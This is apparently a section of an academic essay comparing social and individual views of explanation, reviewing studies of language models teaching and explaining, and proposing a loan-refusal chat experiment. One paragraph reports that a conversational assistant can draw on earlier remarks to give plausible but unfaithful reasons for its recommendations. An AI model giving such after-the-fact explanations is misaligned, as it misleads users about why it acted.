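In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a teaching task that involved no conversation. A simulated learner moved through a network of points connected by one-way links, with a reward at each point. The learner knew only some of the links and had taken the best route it could find. The model saw the full network and the learner's route, and could reveal one link to help the learner collect more reward next time.

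A teacher with an ideal partner model would first use the route to work out what the learner probably doesn't know, and then choose the link with the highest expected benefit:

benefit of a link = sum, over everything the learner might know, of (probability of that knowledge given the route) × (reward with the link − reward without it)

Suppose link A would add 10 points and there is a 70% chance that the learner doesn't know it, while link B would add 20 points and there is a 10% chance that the learner doesn't know it. Pointing out A then adds 7 points on average, and pointing out B adds 2. A teacher who considered only the size of the reward would choose B.

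People use both strategies. The ideal partner model best predicted the choices of most of the language models. Harootonian and colleagues next asked the models to name three links the learner probably didn't know, and then choose what to teach. This exercise had helped human teachers. The models did it well, but their teaching didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse.

This result fits the individual view, since the explainer chose well using only its estimate of what a silent partner knew. The match with the formula does not prove that a model carries out the calculation internally. The researchers had also already decided that the learner should collect as much reward as possible, so nobody had to settle what the teaching was for. An explainer dealing with a loan applicant would first have to find out what the applicant wants, which may be the money, an apology or grounds for a complaint.

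Studies of ordinary chats suggest that the activity of the person receiving the explanation matters. Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, analyzed 397 conversations between people and language models about social and political issues. Richer explanations were associated with greater gains in knowledge only to the extent that users engaged with them mentally. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that users contributed more constructively in conversations where the model gave scaffolded support, in all six kinds of task it examined. Both findings are correlations, so active users may elicit better explanations, rather than better explanations making users more active.

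Tailoring an explanation in advance is a poor substitute for conversation if the result doesn't suit the listener. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4 answered 400 why-questions at three educational levels, and people acting as educators guessed which level each answer was for. Their guesses often differed from the intended level, whichever of the three it was.

### What a system would have to track

On the individual view, an explanation system needs its own model of what is being explained and an estimate of how the user understands it, including what the user wants to know. On the social view, it also needs a record of what it and the user have taken up together: which question is open, who raised it, and whether both treat it as answered.

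| The applicant types | Estimate of the applicant | Record of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| "Was my income too low?" | Probably thinks income decided it | Open question: the effect of income |
| "OK, so it was mostly the move." | Now knows that the address counted | Income question closed; both accept that the address counted more |
| "Would it help to wait?" | Wants to apply again | New open question: the effect of waiting |
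| "Never mind, forget it." | Possibly still wants to know | Question dropped without an answer |

The last row shows why a system needs both the estimate and the record. With only the estimate, it might keep explaining something the applicant has asked it to drop. If it had only the record, it would treat the matter as finished, even though the applicant may have given up out of embarrassment.

*Towards a Computational Architecture for Co-Constructive Explainable Systems* (Booshehri, Buschmeier and colleagues, 2024) is a short paper that presents an early design, outlining the components such a system would need and the role of each. Its keywords include MAPE-K, a standard loop in which self-managing software monitors what is happening, analyzes it, plans a response and executes it, with all four stages drawing on one store of knowledge. At the bank, such a loop could register the question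 about income, infer a mistaken belief, plan to mention the address and then do so. Engineers call the store "shared" because the stages share it, not because the user does. The designer decides whether it contains only an estimate of the applicant or also the questions the applicant and the system have agreed on, so adopting the loop doesn't commit anyone to the social or the individual view.

Later designers have had to handle longer exchanges. In *X-SYS*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) propose a reference architecture for interactive explanation systems and stress that explanations must stay usable across repeated queries. An applicant who asks about waiting needs an answer consistent with the earlier one about the address.

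On either view, the system must keep track of what produced the output. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a travel assistant that recommends family-friendly parks and, when the user asks why, cites his earlier remark that he was traveling with a child. He can't tell whether the remark influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant came up with the reason afterward. An assistant that follows a conversation closely can draw on it for plausible reasons, which can make an unfaithful explanation harder to spot.

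### An experiment that could separate the views

The existing results rule out two extreme positions. Explainees' questions influence what explainers go on to say, so explainers don't simply recite what is in their heads. People can also discover a gap in their understanding by writing an explanation alone, so they don't need a conversation to find one. The results are otherwise consistent with both the social and the individual view.

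The main problem is that researchers have measured who spoke, which side of a game came up and how much people learned, but not what people were trying to explain. Mathur and Desai complain that most evaluations of XAI show people an explanation once and record their reactions, which leaves out the conversation. Even the studies of conversations described here did not ask both people, separately and at the same moment, what they were trying to explain.

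An experiment could do this with refused loans, using text chat and a credit model whose workings the researchers know. Everyone playing an applicant would first write down why they think the bank refused them. The researchers would then put people with similar pictures of the refusal into three conditions:

- *Talking*: the applicant chats freely with a clerk.
- *Reading*: the applicant reads another applicant's chat line by line and can't reply.
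- *Talking without uptake*: the applicant can type questions, but the clerk acknowledges them politely and keeps to the facts and order of an earlier chat.

The software would pause at several points. The applicant and the clerk would each privately write down the question they were trying to answer and what they thought the other had written. Readers would also write down their own question and what they thought the clerk in their chat had written. Judges who didn't know the conditions would decide whether two questions matched in topic, contrast class and kind of reason wanted.

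If the individual view is enough, a person's first picture and the facts they have received should predict their question about equally well in all three conditions, and readers should match the clerk about as often as talkers do. If people settle the question between them, as the social view holds, talkers should match the clerk more often, for example 70% of the time compared with 40% for readers, and most of this advantage should disappear when the clerk ignores their questions.

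Comparing talkers with readers would not be enough, because talkers steer the clerk toward facts that interest them, while readers get facts that interested somebody else. The condition without uptake helps because those applicants can speak but can't steer the clerk. The researchers could also have the clerk change the subject without warning. If the applicant and the clerk have committed to answering a question together, the applicant should object or try to return to the question, even when the new subject is just as useful.

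Finally, the researchers could check each agreed question against the credit model, since some pairs would probably agree on a mistaken question, like the one about income. If talkers agreed with their clerks more often than readers did, but the questions they agreed on had false presuppositions just as often, then conversation would settle what people try to explain without making it more likely that the thing they try to explain exists.
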